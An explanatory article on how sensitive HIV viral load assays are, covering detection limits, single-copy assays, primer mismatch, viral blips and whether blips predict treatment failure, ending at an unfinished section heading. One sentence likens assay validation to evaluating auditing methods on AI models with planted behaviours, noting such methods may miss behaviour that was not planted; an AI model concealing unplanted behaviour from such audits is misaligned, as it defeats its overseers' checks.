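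Doctors noticed the change because some patients now fell into a new category, with HIV detectable but too low to quantify. Henrich, Wood and Kuritzkes (2012), in *Increased Risk of Virologic Rebound in Patients on Antiviral Therapy*, studied two Boston medical centers that switched to a real-time test in 2008 and 2009, one from a test with a limit of 75 copies/ml and the other from a test with a limit of 50. Of 778 treated patients whose first result on the new test was below its quantification limit of 48 copies/ml, 182 had a detectable signal. The old reports had not separated those patients from the other 596.

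The threshold of 50 remained in use because doctors knew what happened to patients below it. Ruelle and colleagues describe it as clinically validated, since those patients have the lowest risk of illness and death. Readings from newer tests also scatter too widely below 50 to give a firm basis for a lower threshold. In 2011, American guidelines adopted a higher threshold, defining treatment failure as a viral load above 200.

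### Why routine tests stop well above three copies

A test that detected every copy of HIV RNA in one milliliter of plasma would still have a 95% detection limit of 3 copies/ml, because the number of copies varies randomly between samples. The three commercial tests that Ruelle and colleagues compared had limits of 15 to 23 copies/ml.

Much of the gap arises because each machine extracts RNA from less than a milliliter of plasma and puts only part of that RNA into the reaction. The fourth column below applies the formula to the amount that reaches the reaction, assuming the test detects every copy in it.

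| Test | Plasma extracted | Plasma equivalent reaching the reaction | Limit if every copy counted | Limit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.5 ml | 0.39 ml | 7.7 copies/ml | 14.8 copies/ml |
| Abbott | 0.6 ml | 0.33 ml | 9.1 copies/ml | 18.9 copies/ml |
| Roche | 0.85 ml | 0.57 ml | 5.3 copies/ml | 23.2 copies/ml |

The rest of the gap implies that the Siemens and Abbott tests detected about half of the copies that reached the reaction, and the Roche test about a quarter. Some RNA breaks or stays behind during extraction, and the enzyme does not turn all of the rest into DNA. The Roche figure is uncertain, though, because Ruelle and colleagues tested only ten samples per level. A single miss at 25 copies/ml pushed the fitted limit above 20 copies/ml, the level at which the manufacturer says the test can already give a reliable number.

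Measuring the amount of virus takes more copies than detecting it. When a reaction contains m copies on average, chance alone gives the count a relative standard deviation of 1/√m. An average of three copies is enough for a 95% chance of detection, but the standard deviation would be 58% of the mean. At 50 copies/ml, the three reactions each contain between 16 and 29 copies on average, which lowers it to between 19% and 25%. Better chemistry could not reduce it further without more plasma.

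### Repeat readings near 50

Ruelle and colleagues measured larger variation at 50 copies/ml. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 34% for the Roche test, 43% for the Siemens and 68% for the Abbott. Ten samples labelled 50 copies/ml averaged 66 on the Roche test, 35 on the Siemens and 33 on the Abbott. A patient with that viral load would usually be "detectable" at one Brussels hospital and "undetectable" at the other two.

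Results from patient samples varied in the same way. For each test, the laboratories retested 40 samples three times each, all of which had given a detectable reading below 50. Depending on the test, 21 to 23 of the 40 samples had at least one "not detected" result. With Abbott's test, six of the 40 also had at least one reading above 50.

Ruelle and colleagues then searched their records for blips, meaning readings between 50 and 100 with readings below 50 before and after. They still had all three frozen samples for 26 blips and retested them. The same pattern appeared in only five cases. In the other 21, the blip sample now read below 50, though virus was still detectable in 16 of those 21.

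The retest found virus in 21 of the 26 samples, but only five again read above 50, so most of the blips that failed to repeat were not false alarms about the presence of virus. The researchers had picked these samples because one reading had come out high, so a lower second reading was likely even if the concentration in the tube had never changed. The experiment shows that a single reading of 70 is poor evidence of a rise, but it cannot show whether the patient's viral load rose slightly on the day of the blood draw.

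### Testing more plasma

To measure virus below 20 copies/ml, researchers use more plasma. Wang and Palmer (2018) report in *Single-molecule techniques to quantify and genetically characterise persistent HIV* that the original single-copy assay, from 2003, uses 7 ml, which makes it 20 to 50 times as sensitive as commercial tests.

*Amplifying and Quantifying HIV-1 RNA in HIV Infected Individuals* (2011) describes the procedure. A technician spins the plasma at 170,000 times the force of gravity for half an hour to collect the virus at the bottom of the tube, then extracts the RNA into 55 microliters of liquid. Three wells each receive 10 microliters. If one well contains one copy and the other two contain none, the result is 0.3 copies/ml, the protocol's stated limit of detection.

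This figure is the smallest result above zero that the assay can give and corresponds to an average of one copy across the three wells. It is not a 95% limit, because even with flawless chemistry the assay would miss a sample at that level 37% of the time. The three wells hold only 30 of the 55 microliters, so they test the equivalent of 3.8 ml of plasma, and the 95% limit could not be lower than about 0.8 copies/ml.

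Before the spin, the technician adds 30,000 particles of a bird virus as an *internal standard*. If the assay recovers fewer than half of them, the laboratory discards the result. This happens with about 10% of patient samples, probably because of fat in the plasma. The standard can be used to detect a failed extraction, but the protocol warns against using it to correct the HIV count, because antibodies in a patient's blood probably bind to HIV and make it behave differently from a virus grown in a laboratory.

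Later versions waste less of the sample. *Persistent HIV-1 Viremia on Antiretroviral Therapy*, a review, reports that one version tested about half of the extracted material, while its successor tested about 80%. When both tested equal volumes of the same plasma, the successor detected virus in 55% of the samples that had tested negative on the older one. The successor also differed in other ways, so the larger share tested may not explain all of the improvement.

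The replicate method avoids manual work by repeating an automated commercial test on many portions of one sample. The laboratory calculates the viral load from the share of positive results. Jacobs and colleagues compared the nine-test version with iSCA v2, a manual single-copy assay, on prepared standards. Repeat readings varied by 34% on average with the replicate method and by 68% with the manual assay. But the replicate method read far too low, averaging 6.1 copies/ml on samples labeled 20 copies/ml, while the manual assay averaged 17.1.

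On the prepared standards, the manual assay had the lower 95% detection limit, 2.3 copies/ml compared with 3.0 for the automated assay. But on plasma from 50 treated patients, the automated assay found virus in 82% of samples and the manual assay in only 62%. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that spinning a patient's plasma concentrates substances, absent from clean laboratory standards, that interfere with the later steps. Evaluators who check their methods on AI models with a planted behavior similarly risk favoring a method that is worse at finding behavior that was not planted.

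### A blinded comparison

Bakkour Coco, Stone and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison of these assays in *Comparison of manual and automated ultrasensitive assays for residual HIV-1 in plasma*. They sent coded tubes to several laboratories without revealing which ones contained virus.

In a first round, researchers tested five RNA assays and two assays for p24, an HIV protein. For each of two HIV subtypes, B and C, they assembled 50 tubes: 20 from infected blood donors whose virus had gone undetected in routine screening, 20 with known dilutions and 10 without HIV. All five RNA assays detected the dilutions at 3 copies/ml and above. An automated method with 18 replicates detected virus in 95% of the subtype B donor samples, while the other four assays detected it in 50% to 65%. The comparison was not quite fair, because the automated method used twice as much plasma as some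 of the other assays, and the researchers had selected donor samples in which earlier replicate testing, partly with the same commercial test, had found virus.

The p24 assays detected virus in only 5% to 20% of the donor samples. One of them was positive for every known dilution, but this is weak evidence of high sensitivity because its readings did not rise with the amount of virus and it was also positive for one of ten samples without HIV.

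In the second round, three RNA assays tested 144 tubes of subtype B, this time all using the same volume of plasma. The automated method, reduced to nine replicates, ran in three laboratories. The other two assays were iSCA v2 and HMMC gag, a manual assay common in trials of possible HIV cures. The tubes included duplicates of 40 samples from 20 patients on ART. The last column below is the average of the two before it, which gives the chance of finding virus when only one tube is tested.

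| Assay | 50% detection limit, copies/ml (95% interval) | Virus found in at least one of two tubes | In both | Per single tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMC gag | 0.40 (0.34–0.45) | 72.5% | 37.5% | 55% |
| iSCA v2 | 0.41 (0.02–0.80) | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Automated, three laboratories | 0.25 (0–0.51), 0.94 (0.17–1.70), 0.27 (0.01–0.52) | 72.5% to 90% | 52.5% to 62.5% | 64% to 73% |

These limits are for a 50% chance of detection, so they look lower than the 95% limits in other papers. Under the Poisson formula, a 95% chance requires 4.3 times the concentration, so the range of 0.25 to 0.94 copies/ml becomes roughly 1.1 to 4.1 copies/ml. The laboratory with the limit of 0.94 used the same machine and method as the other two. Its higher limit may be due to chance, since the intervals are wide and Bakkour Coco and colleagues found no significant difference in reproducibility between the laboratories.

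The two manual assays did equally well on the prepared dilutions, but iSCA v2 again found virus in fewer patient samples. To test whether patient plasma caused this, the researchers diluted the same virus in commercial plasma without HIV and in pooled plasma from well-suppressed patients. No assay did worse in the patient plasma. This is evidence against the explanation Jacobs and colleagues proposed, although pooling may have diluted any substance that interferes in particular patients' samples.

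### What 29 positives out of 54 mean

Bakkour Coco and colleagues also tested a control labeled 5 copies/ml, which a quality-assurance program at Duke University supplies to laboratories. They ran three half-milliliter replicates from each of 18 tubes. Of the 54 replicates, 29 were positive, and all three from one tube were negative.

Since 25 of the 54 were negative, the Poisson formula gives the average number of detections per replicate, m, as

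m = ln(54/25) = 0.77

Each replicate used half a milliliter, so simple counting gives 1.54 copies/ml. The published figure is 2.46, with a 95% interval of 1.55 to 3.38.

The difference is a correction for copies that the test misses. In the 2020 study, Bakkour and colleagues diluted virus from five sources and compared the concentrations on the labels with those they got by counting. The labeled concentrations were on average 1.6 times as high, so they estimated that the test has a 62.5% chance of detecting each copy (1/1.6 = 0.625). Multiplying 1.54 by 1.6 gives 2.46, the published number.

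The control's estimated concentration is still half its label. The count of 29 positives in 54 replicates determines only the product of the concentration and the chance of detecting each copy. The tube could have contained about 2.5 copies/ml with a 62.5% chance of detecting each copy, or the labeled concentration with a chance of only 31%. The control labeled 20 copies/ml doesn't settle which is right. It was positive in 52 of 54 replicates, which implies about 10.5 copies/ml if the chance is 62.5%. That is again half the label, but with only two negatives the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 17. Bakkour Coco and colleagues instead averaged the machine's numerical readings for that control and got 18.

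The labels come from a Roche test, while the 1.6 comes from other samples that the researchers measured with the Aptima test itself. The detection limit of such an assay can therefore be off by a factor of two even if every count is right.

### False positives near the floor

The second round included 12 tubes of plasma without HIV. HMMC gag gave one false positive, and so did the automated method in one of its three laboratories, each at the lowest value the assay can report. The other runs gave no false positives, but with 12 tubes that rules out only false-positive rates above 22%.

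The evidence for the automated method is better. Bakkour and colleagues ran 447 replicates on plasma from ten people without HIV, and none was positive. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate per replicate is probably below 0.7%. But a sample counts as positive if any of its replicates does, so the rate per sample could be as high as 6% with nine replicates and 26% with 45. Running more replicates therefore makes a false positive more likely, although it also reduces the chance of missing virus.

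Manual work can also produce false positives. In the first round, the original single-copy assay was positive for three of ten HIV-free samples in the subtype C set, with one reading as high as 13 copies/ml. It was negative for all ten when the same plasma appeared in the subtype B set, so the likely cause is contamination in the laboratory. To guard against this, the published protocol recommends a retest when only one of the three wells is positive, but a sample with a single real copy will often be negative on the retest.

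In samples from people who have HIV, a false positive can be impossible to distinguish from a trace of virus. Bakkour Coco and colleagues used pooled patient plasma as a diluent after it had tested negative in 45 replicates. In the blinded round, iSCA v2 and one of the automated laboratories each found a signal in one of two tubes of this plasma, again at the lowest reportable value. The signals could be errors or traces of virus, because 45 negative replicates are compatible with an average of up to three detections in that volume. At that level, nine more replicates would detect virus 45% of the time.

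The collection tube can also affect viral load readings. Lubelchek, Max and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability at the Lower Limits of HIV-1 RNA Quantification in Clinical Samples*, looked back at 419 stable patients in Chicago whose hospital had changed from Amplicor, a PCR test, to a branched-DNA test in 2005. The share of readings above 75 copies/ml fell from 39% before the change to 5% afterwards. Lower sensitivity in the new test would not fully explain this drop, because readings above 400, which both tests can easily detect, also fell from 10% to under 1%. The hospital collected blood in tubes with a gel that separates plasma from cells, and earlier studies had linked those tubes to falsely high PCR results, especially when laboratories froze the plasma in them. The branched-DNA test seemed less affected.

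### Viruses that the primers do not fit

More plasma and more replicates help only if the test can detect the patient's virus. PCR begins when *primers*, short pieces of manufactured DNA, attach to a matching stretch of the virus's genes. HIV mutates quickly, and in some patients that stretch has changed enough that the primers attach poorly or not at all.

The original single-copy assay uses primers that target a gene called gag. Its developers chose them from American subtype B sequences available in 2001 and 2002. *Comparative Analysis of Measures of Viral Reservoirs in HIV-1 Eradication Studies* reports that the primers work for about 80% of people with subtype B. *Improved Single Copy Assays for Quantification of Persistent HIV-1 Viremia* (Cillo, Vagratian and colleagues, 2014) reports that the assay copies 15% to 30% of samples inefficiently.

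If the primers fail completely for a share s of patients, the chance of a negative result becomes

P(negative) = s + (1 − s)·exp(−e·c·v)

Testing more plasma shrinks only the second term. With s at 20%, the assay would miss one infected patient in five at any concentration. Real assays miss fewer patients than this at high concentrations, because most mismatches are partial. But offsetting a mismatch that cuts e a hundredfold requires a hundred times as much plasma.

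Cillo and colleagues designed new primers for the integrase region, a more stable part of the genome, and improved the extraction. Of 12 treated patients who had tested negative on the old assay, eight tested positive on the new one, though the better extraction may account for some of those results. The new assay also missed virus in four of the 13 patients who had tested positive on the old one, so neither could fully replace the other. Seven patients gave more than 20 ml of plasma for a larger version of the new test. It detected virus in four of the five who had tested negative at the standard volume, which shows that those four negatives were due to too little plasma rather than failed primers.

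The integrase primers can also miss some viral variants. Subtype C viruses differ from one of the primers by a single letter, so Bakkour Coco and colleagues left the first version of that assay out of their subtype C round. In their second round, iSCA v2 gave a viral load for one untreated patient about a hundred times lower than the other assays did. Many commercial tests reduce the risk by targeting two separate stretches of the genome, so that a mutation in one leaves the other intact.

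A dilution series does not reveal a mismatch between the primers and some patients' virus if the virus in the series fits the primers, as a manufacturer's reference strain usually will. Cillo and colleagues found the problem by running the old assay and a commercial test on samples from ten patients with more than 1,000 copies/ml. Chance cannot explain a low reading at that concentration, and the old assay's results were far too low for three of the ten.

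## Repeated measurement of treated patients: residual virus and blips

Researchers don't know a patient's true viral load, as they do a prepared sample's, so they have retested treated people, either with a more sensitive assay or many times with an ordinary one. The more sensitive assay shows how much virus a routine negative result can miss. Frequent testing helps explain why patients who usually test negative occasionally test positive.

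### Virus below 50 copies/ml

Maldarelli, Palmer and colleagues (2007) used the original single-copy assay to retest stored plasma from a drug trial in *ART Suppresses Plasma HIV-1 RNA to a Stable Set Point*. They chose patients whose routine results were below 50 copies/ml at every visit from week 24 to week 60 of treatment. Of the 130 with a valid result at week 60, about 83% still had measurable virus. The median was 3.1 copies/ml, and the highest reading was 174.

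The other 17% tested below 0.6 copies/ml, the lowest value the assay could give with the 3 ml of plasma available. They may still have had virus in their blood, because the assay's three wells hold the equivalent of only about 1.6 ml of plasma. A patient with 1 copy/ml would therefore test negative 19% of the time even if the assay detected every copy in the wells. The researchers had also excluded 12 patients whose virus the primers copied poorly, some of whom might have tested negative too.

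The level of this residual viremia, the virus that stays in plasma during successful treatment, did not depend on which drugs the patients took. It was higher in people who had more virus before treatment, though that difference explained only 17% of the variation. Maldarelli and colleagues concluded that the drugs were already blocking new rounds of infection, and that at least part of the remaining virus came from long-lived cells infected before treatment.

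They then tested 117 of the patients up to five times each between weeks 60 and 110 and found no significant decline, but this result has its own detection limit. The data ruled out a half-life shorter than 67 weeks, but a slow decline could easily have gone unnoticed. A half-life of 67 weeks would have removed 40% of the virus over those 50 weeks.

Longer studies did find a decline, though they disagree about its speed. Wang and Palmer describe 40 patients followed for seven years, in whom the virus at first halved every 39 weeks and then stopped falling perceptibly, with an overall median of 3 copies/ml. That half-life is hard to reconcile with the earlier analysis, which had ruled out one as short as 67 weeks for the second year. Bakkour and colleagues cite a later estimate of a 6% fall per year after the fourth year of treatment. In their own patients the fall was 14% per year, and most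 had less than 1 copy/ml. *Rapid clearance of inducible HIV-1 proviruses after initiation of antiretroviral therapy* (2025) followed people on a modern drug combination, in whom the residual virus halved about every 23 weeks after the first month or so. Only 12.5% still had between 10 and 50 copies/ml at the end.

Each patient's level of residual virus also seems to persist over time. According to *Intact and Defective HIV Provirus Changes During Antiretroviral Therapy* (2025), patients treated in the chronic stage of infection who had at least 0.49 copies/ml after two years usually still did after four to six years, and those below that level usually stayed below it. A few people, at the top of the range, have virus that routine tests keep detecting. Bakkour Coco and colleagues note that this can happen even when a patient takes every dose and the virus has no drug resistance, because some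 infected cells with a slightly damaged viral genome keep producing viral particles.

### Ten patients, 36 visits each

Doctors worried that blips, isolated readings above 50 copies/ml, might be an early sign of drug resistance. To test this, Nettles, Kieffer and colleagues (2005), in *Intermittent HIV-1 Viremia (Blips) and Drug Resistance in 10 Patients Receiving HAART*, followed ten patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital whose results had been stable below 50 copies/ml for a median of almost three years. (HAART is an older name for ART.) Each patient gave blood every two or three days, far more often than in routine care, for a total of 36 samples over three to four months. Two independent laboratories measured the viral load each time.

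Ten patients each made 36 visits, and two laboratories measured their viral load each time, giving 713 results out of a possible 720. Of these, 26 (3.6%) were above 50 copies/ml. If consecutive high readings count as one blip, nine of the ten patients had a total of 18 blips. The median blip was 79 copies/ml and the highest was 201. Fifteen of the 18 were gone by the next visit. The reported median duration of 2.5 days is roughly the gap between visits, so the true duration may have been much shorter.

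One laboratory found nine of the blips and the other found eight, but only one blip appeared in both sets of results. If the virus had risen to 79 copies/ml each time, about half of the blips should have appeared in both, even with the wide measurement scatter that Nettles and colleagues assumed. They concluded that most blips were random variation around a steady level well below 50 copies/ml.

They also looked for resistance in two viral genes that the drugs target. They sequenced 951 copies of one and 1,079 of the other, including 121 and 163 from blip samples, and found no new resistance mutations before or during blips. With about five sequences per gene at each visit, they had a one-in-three chance of missing a mutation carried by a fifth of the virus. But resistant virus that was becoming more common should have shown up later, and more than a thousand sequences from the 30 days after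 blips contained no new resistance mutations either. Some of the virus in blips was identical to virus from the same patient's reservoir.

One patient fits the theory of random variation less well. *Viral Dynamics Primer Blips*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Washington, notes that patient 154 had 12 high readings in five episodes, the longest with five readings. Those 12 were almost half of the high readings in the study. About 17% of this patient's readings were high, compared with about 2% in the other nine patients, so the ten cannot all have had the same steady level. The theory also assumes that each reading is independent of the last. If the 12 high readings came at 12 different visits in random order, a run of five would occur less than one time in ten.

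### More samples, more blips

The largest recent study, *Understanding viral blips in people with HIV on antiretroviral therapy* (Sörstedt, Nilsson and colleagues, 2026), found blips in far fewer people. It used a national registry that covers more than 99% of people with HIV in Sweden. The study followed 4,210 people who had started treatment since 2007, for a median of 5.5 years, and defined a blip as a reading of 50 to 500 copies/ml between two readings below 50. Of 60,066 samples, 1,180 (2.0%) were blips, and 853 people (20%) had at least one. The rate was 4.35 blips per 100 person-years of follow-up.

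By the same measure, the Johns Hopkins patients had about 660 blips per 100 person-years, roughly 150 times the Swedish rate. But 3.6% of their readings were high, compared with 2.0% of the Swedish readings. Almost all of the difference in blip rates comes from how often the researchers tested.

Swedish patients gave a median of 2.2 samples a year. At a 2% chance per sample, 100 people followed for a year would have 220 samples and 4.3 or 4.4 blips, which is the published rate. (This only checks the arithmetic, since both figures come from the same data.) For the Johns Hopkins patients, the chance of at least one high reading in n independent readings is

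1 − (1 − 0.036)^n

With 36 readings, a patient has about a 74% chance of at least one recorded blip. The second laboratory doubled the readings to about 71 per patient, which raises the chance to 93%, consistent with the nine out of ten patients who had one. Over the same three months or so, a Swedish patient would give 0.6 samples on average and have about a 1% chance of a recorded blip.

Kanapathipillai, McManus and colleagues saw the effect within one study of 5,040 patients in Asia and Australia (*The Significance of HIV 'Blips' in Resource-Limited Settings*, 2014). Clinics in richer countries tested every 91 days and recorded 5.0 blips per 100 person-years, while clinics in poorer countries tested every 175 days and recorded 3.2. The share of tests that showed a blip was almost the same, at 1.5% in the richer countries and 1.6% in the poorer ones.

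The proportion of patients who have ever had a blip is therefore hard to compare between studies. *Prevalence and Predictive Value of Intermittent Viremia With Combination HIV Therapy* (2001) reported 40% over a median of 84 weeks. *Viral blips during suppressive antiretroviral treatment* (Sörstedt, Nilsson and colleagues, 2016), an earlier analysis of the Swedish registry, reported 10%. The share of samples that are blips is a better measure, and in that earlier analysis it was again 2.0%. Counting failures by prompt, as Anthropic did for Claude 2, has the same drawback, because the count grows with the number of answers sampled per prompt.

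### How far chance can push a reading

Whether random variation can explain blips depends on the patient's steady viral level. One source of variation is the number of virus copies the test happens to detect. In the Brussels comparison by Ruelle and colleagues, the Roche test detected about one copy for every 7 copies/ml in the plasma, so a reading above 50 copies/ml required at least eight detected copies. The Poisson formula gives the probability of detecting eight or more at any true level.

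Counting is only one source of scatter, so the table below also uses the total variation that the Brussels laboratories measured with three tests, assuming that the logarithms of the readings follow a bell curve. The last column uses the standard deviation that Nettles and colleagues assumed for the test they used, 0.39 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which means that a typical error multiplies or divides the reading by about 2.5.

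| Steady level in the patient | Reads above 50 by counting noise alone | With the scatter measured in Brussels | With the spread assumed at Johns Hopkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 copies/ml | 22% | 20% to 25% | 40% |
| 25 copies/ml | 3% | 2.5% to 9% | 22% |
| 3 copies/ml | 1 in 50 million | not measured | 0.09% |

At a steady 40 copies/ml, a patient would have a "blip" at every fourth or fifth visit. Measurement variation alone could easily produce the observed rates of 2% to 4% at 25 copies/ml, but not at 3 copies/ml, the typical level in the study by Maldarelli and colleagues. At that level the test would detect 0.4 copies on average, and it would have to detect 11 to give a reading close to 79. The chance of that is less than one in 500 billion, and it would be even lower with a test that detected more of the copies. The Johns Hopkins spread gives a much higher figure, but it is still only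 about one reading above 50 in 1,100, and nobody has checked that this spread holds so far from the average.

So a patient with a result of 79 either had much more than 3 copies/ml in the blood that day or received a false result. The type of collection tube that probably caused falsely high results in Chicago could explain some blips, but not the Swedish rate. Sörstedt and colleagues (2016) counted samples from each clinic only once it had a different type of tube and a newer test, and 2.0% of those samples were still blips.

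The Johns Hopkins patients may well have had more than 3 copies/ml. Nettles and colleagues estimated a steady level of 10 to 20. With their assumed spread, a level of 10 fits the 3.6% of readings observed above 50, while a level of 20 would put 15% above 50. With the narrower spread measured in Brussels, the level would have to be between 14 and 28. Both ranges are plausible. aidsmap's *Viral load blips are likely due to lab error* reports that these patients had a median of 516,000 copies/ml before treatment, and people who start with more virus tend to keep more.

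The explanation fits the Swedish data less well. A patient with a steady 25 copies/ml should test between 20 and 50 about half of the time. Only 6% of all Swedish samples fell in that range, and only 10% of samples from people who had blips. Older tests could not measure down to 20, so the true shares are higher, but probably not high enough to fit the explanation. Too many blips were also large. Nettles and colleagues calculated that if blips came from random variation around 20 copies/ml, 96.4% of them would be below 200. In Sweden, 11.5% of blips were between 200 and 500, and the study did not count anything higher as a blip. In the Asian and Australian data, which had no upper limit, more than a third reached 200. Measurement scatter can explain many of the blips below 100, which made up two thirds of the Swedish total, but the large ones need another explanation.

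### Bursts from the reservoir

One possible cause of blips is the reservoir of dormant infected cells. These cells occasionally wake up and release virus, and if enough of them did so at once, the viral load would actually rise. Conway and Coombs (2011), in *A Stochastic Model of Latently Infected Cell Reactivation and Viral Blip Generation*, calculated how often this should happen. In their model, each dormant cell can divide, die or wake at random. Cells that wake release virus until they die, and the body steadily clears the virus. They computed the full probability distribution of the viral load rather than its average.

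When the average was 25 or 35 copies/ml, the model produced occasional blips of 50 to 100 copies/ml. Most simulated patients who started at 60 copies/ml fell below 50 within two or three days, and larger blips ended within 8 to 10 days. This closely resembles the Johns Hopkins results. But when Conway and Coombs raised the effectiveness of the drugs to a modern level, the average fell to 3 or 4 copies/ml, and the chance of a blip became too small for them to calculate. At 3 copies/ml, an adult's three liters of plasma hold about 9,000 copies. A real rise to 79 copies/ml would bring the total to nearly 240,000, and cells activating independently will almost never produce such a rise.

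Something would have to wake many cells together or let the virus spread for a few days. In Conway and Coombs's simulation, an unrelated infection pushed the virus above 50 by briefly multiplying the cells HIV can infect and speeding up the waking of dormant infected cells. They inferred that blips in patients who reliably take modern drugs are a sign of some other condition. Nettles and colleagues had earlier found no link between blips and colds, stomach upsets or the flu vaccine, which nine of their ten patients received during the study. With only 18 blips, they could have missed a moderate effect.

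The model also predicts that the chance of a blip halves every 6 to 18 months. In the 2026 Swedish data, blips made up 1.8% of samples in the first year of treatment, 3.4% in the second and about 2% from then on, so the chance did not halve as predicted. *Determinants of HIV-1 reservoir size and long-term dynamics during suppressive ART* (2019) did find that blips became rarer with time.

That study also found that people with a larger reservoir 18 months into treatment were more likely to have blips later. Similarly, in Sweden, people who started treatment soon after infection, before a large reservoir could form, had blips at 0.6 times the rate of others. These findings are consistent with both real bursts of virus and measurement scatter, though they are often taken to favor bursts. A larger reservoir probably also means a higher steady level, which puts more readings above 50 by chance.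 Testing the same blood sample twice helps distinguish bursts from scatter. Both the Johns Hopkins comparison and the Brussels retests of stored samples that had shown blips favored scatter, at least for small blips.

### Missed doses

A patient who skips pills for a week and then resumes could have a blip of any size. At Johns Hopkins, blips were somewhat more common when patients reported missed doses, but the difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.08). The researchers also measured drug levels at every visit, and 78% of blips occurred when the level was above the recommended minimum.

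In the Swedish cohort, blips were not associated with missed doses, but Sörstedt and colleagues write that this finding is "the absence of evidence rather than … evidence of absence". The questionnaire asked only about the previous seven days, 39% of the patients never answered it, and the typical gap between samples was about five months. A patient could have stopped treatment for a month between samples and still truthfully reported no missed doses in the past week.

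Their comparison of drug classes raises the same question. People taking protease inhibitors had blips at 1.22 times the rate of people taking integrase inhibitors, a newer class. Swedish doctors used to prefer protease inhibitors for patients they expected to miss doses, because the virus does not easily become resistant to them, so the difference may reflect which patients received them. The drugs themselves may also contribute. Protease inhibitors act late in the virus's life cycle, when an infected cell can still release particles that cannot infect anything, and a viral load test counts the RNA in those particles too.

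Long-acting injections make it possible to partly test whether missed pills cause blips, since patients on them have no daily pills to forget. *Virologic Outcomes After Long-Acting Antiretroviral Therapy Initiation With and Without Viremia* (2026) found that 11.9% of patients who had switched to injections with a suppressed viral load had a blip within 96 weeks. In two trials of daily pills, Molina, Orkin and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Viral Blips Through Week 192*, found blips in 12.6% of participants over their first 96 weeks of treatment. Blips can therefore occur without missed pills, but the similar figures are weak evidence of how much missed pills contribute, because the two groups differed in how long they had been on treatment and probably in how often they gave blood.

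### Do blips predict treatment failure?

In the 2026 Swedish study, people with blips had a lower rate of treatment failure than people without them. The researchers defined failure as two readings in a row above 200 copies/ml, or one above 1,000, in someone whose virus had been suppressed. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups reach an outcome, was 0.54 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.71). Taken literally, this would mean that having a blip roughly halves the risk of failure. Readings between 20 and 50 copies/ml appeared just as protective, with a hazard ratio of 0.51.

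It is hard to see how a rise in virus could protect anyone, and a simpler explanation is the way the study counted time. Sörstedt and colleagues stopped following people when their treatment failed, which they acknowledge left those people less time to have a blip. If blips occur at the Swedish rate and are unrelated to failure, someone whose treatment fails after two years has had an 8% chance of a blip, compared with 21% for someone followed for 5.5 years without failure. Blips would then be more common among people whose treatment did not fail, even if blips did nothing to protect them.

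The published totals allow a rough correction. Treatment failed in 66 of the 853 people with blips and in 321 of the 3,357 without. Dividing these proportions by each group's median follow-up, 7.9 and 5.0 years, gives failure rates whose ratio, with blips to without, is 0.51, close to the published figure. But the people with blips went a median of 2.6 years before their first one, and by definition nobody in that group failed during that time. If those years count as time without a blip, the ratio rises to about 0.86. With only 66 failures in the blip group, that is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Because the calculation uses medians instead of each person's own dates, it shows only the direction and rough size of the bias.

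Molina and colleagues avoided this problem by counting each participant as blip-free until their first blip and as having blips only afterwards. Their hazard ratio was 3.79 (2.32 to 6.18), the opposite of the Swedish result. Viral rebound occurred in 23 of 169 participants with blips (13.6%) and 71 of 1,169 without (6.1%).

But their outcome was a much milder event, two consecutive readings of at least 50 copies/ml. A patient whose true level stayed at 40 copies/ml would often have blips and would sometimes have two high readings in a row. Of the 23 rebounds after a blip, 11 stayed below 200 copies/ml. Some of the association may therefore come from calling the same slightly raised level a blip the first time and a rebound the second.

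The 2016 Swedish study supports this interpretation. It used the same registry but defined failure as either two readings of 50 or more or a single reading above 500, and it found more failures among people with blips. Only 27 patients met this definition, and 26 of them later became undetectable again, most without changing drugs.

A low threshold for failure does not always produce an association, though. Kanapathipillai and colleagues also used two readings of at least 50 and found no effect of earlier blips, with a hazard ratio of 0.97 (0.77 to 1.23). They also found no effect with thresholds of 200, 400 or 1,000. One possible reason is that their consecutive readings were usually three to six months apart. In the trials, a second reading one week after the first was enough, so a single short episode could count as a rebound.

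The evidence is more consistent for viral loads that stay elevated or rise further. Conway and Coombs cite a study of 3,530 Canadian patients in which blips above 500 copies/ml doubled the risk of failure, while smaller blips did not raise it. *Virological failure and all-cause mortality in HIV-positive adults with low-level viremia* (2017) grouped 1,015 Swedish patients by viral load and recorded how many later moved into a higher category. This happened to 23% of those with continuous suppression, 34% of those with 50 to 199 copies/ml, and 42% of those with 200 to 999, although the last group had to reach 1,000 to count. Nettles and colleagues had similarly advised more concern about readings above 200 or high readings confirmed by a second test.

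In the Asian and Australian clinics, doctors changed the drugs of 209 of 866 patients after a single raised reading, without waiting for a second test. Kanapathipillai and colleagues think many of those changes were unnecessary.

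## Patients followed after a negative result: rebound and transmission

A laboratory can measure how often a viral load test misses virus, but only following patients shows whether a miss matters. Researchers have closely studied whether the virus returns when a person stops treatment and whether a treated person infects a sexual partner. Even the most sensitive tests have come back negative in people whose virus later returned. Yet a viral load below 200 copies/ml, a much less stringent result, has reliably identified people who do not infect their partners.

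### Infected cells that make no virus

When HIV infects a CD4 cell, it inserts a DNA copy of its genes into the cell's chromosomes. Most infected cells then produce virus and soon die. A few go into a resting state first, and these make up the reservoir that ART leaves behind.

A plasma test misses resting infected cells because they release no virus into the plasma. In *Extensive virologic and immunologic characterization in an HIV-infected individual*, Cummins, Rizza and colleagues (2017) cite a half-life of about 44 months for these cells. At that rate, eliminating them would take more than 60 years of perfect treatment.

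Laboratories can test the cells themselves in two main ways. PCR can detect viral DNA, but most of that DNA is defective and cannot restart an infection. In a *viral outgrowth assay*, the laboratory stimulates millions of CD4 cells in culture and checks whether any virus grows. This detects only virus that can replicate, but one round of stimulation does not activate all of it.

Both methods are limited by the number of cells a person can give. Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2016), in *Real-Time Predictions of Reservoir Size and Rebound Time during Antiretroviral Therapy Interruption*, assume that a typical treated adult has a million cells with working virus among a trillion CD4 cells. If a treatment removed 99.9% of these infected cells, a laboratory would have to culture three billion CD4 cells for a 95% chance of including one of those left.

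### The Boston patients

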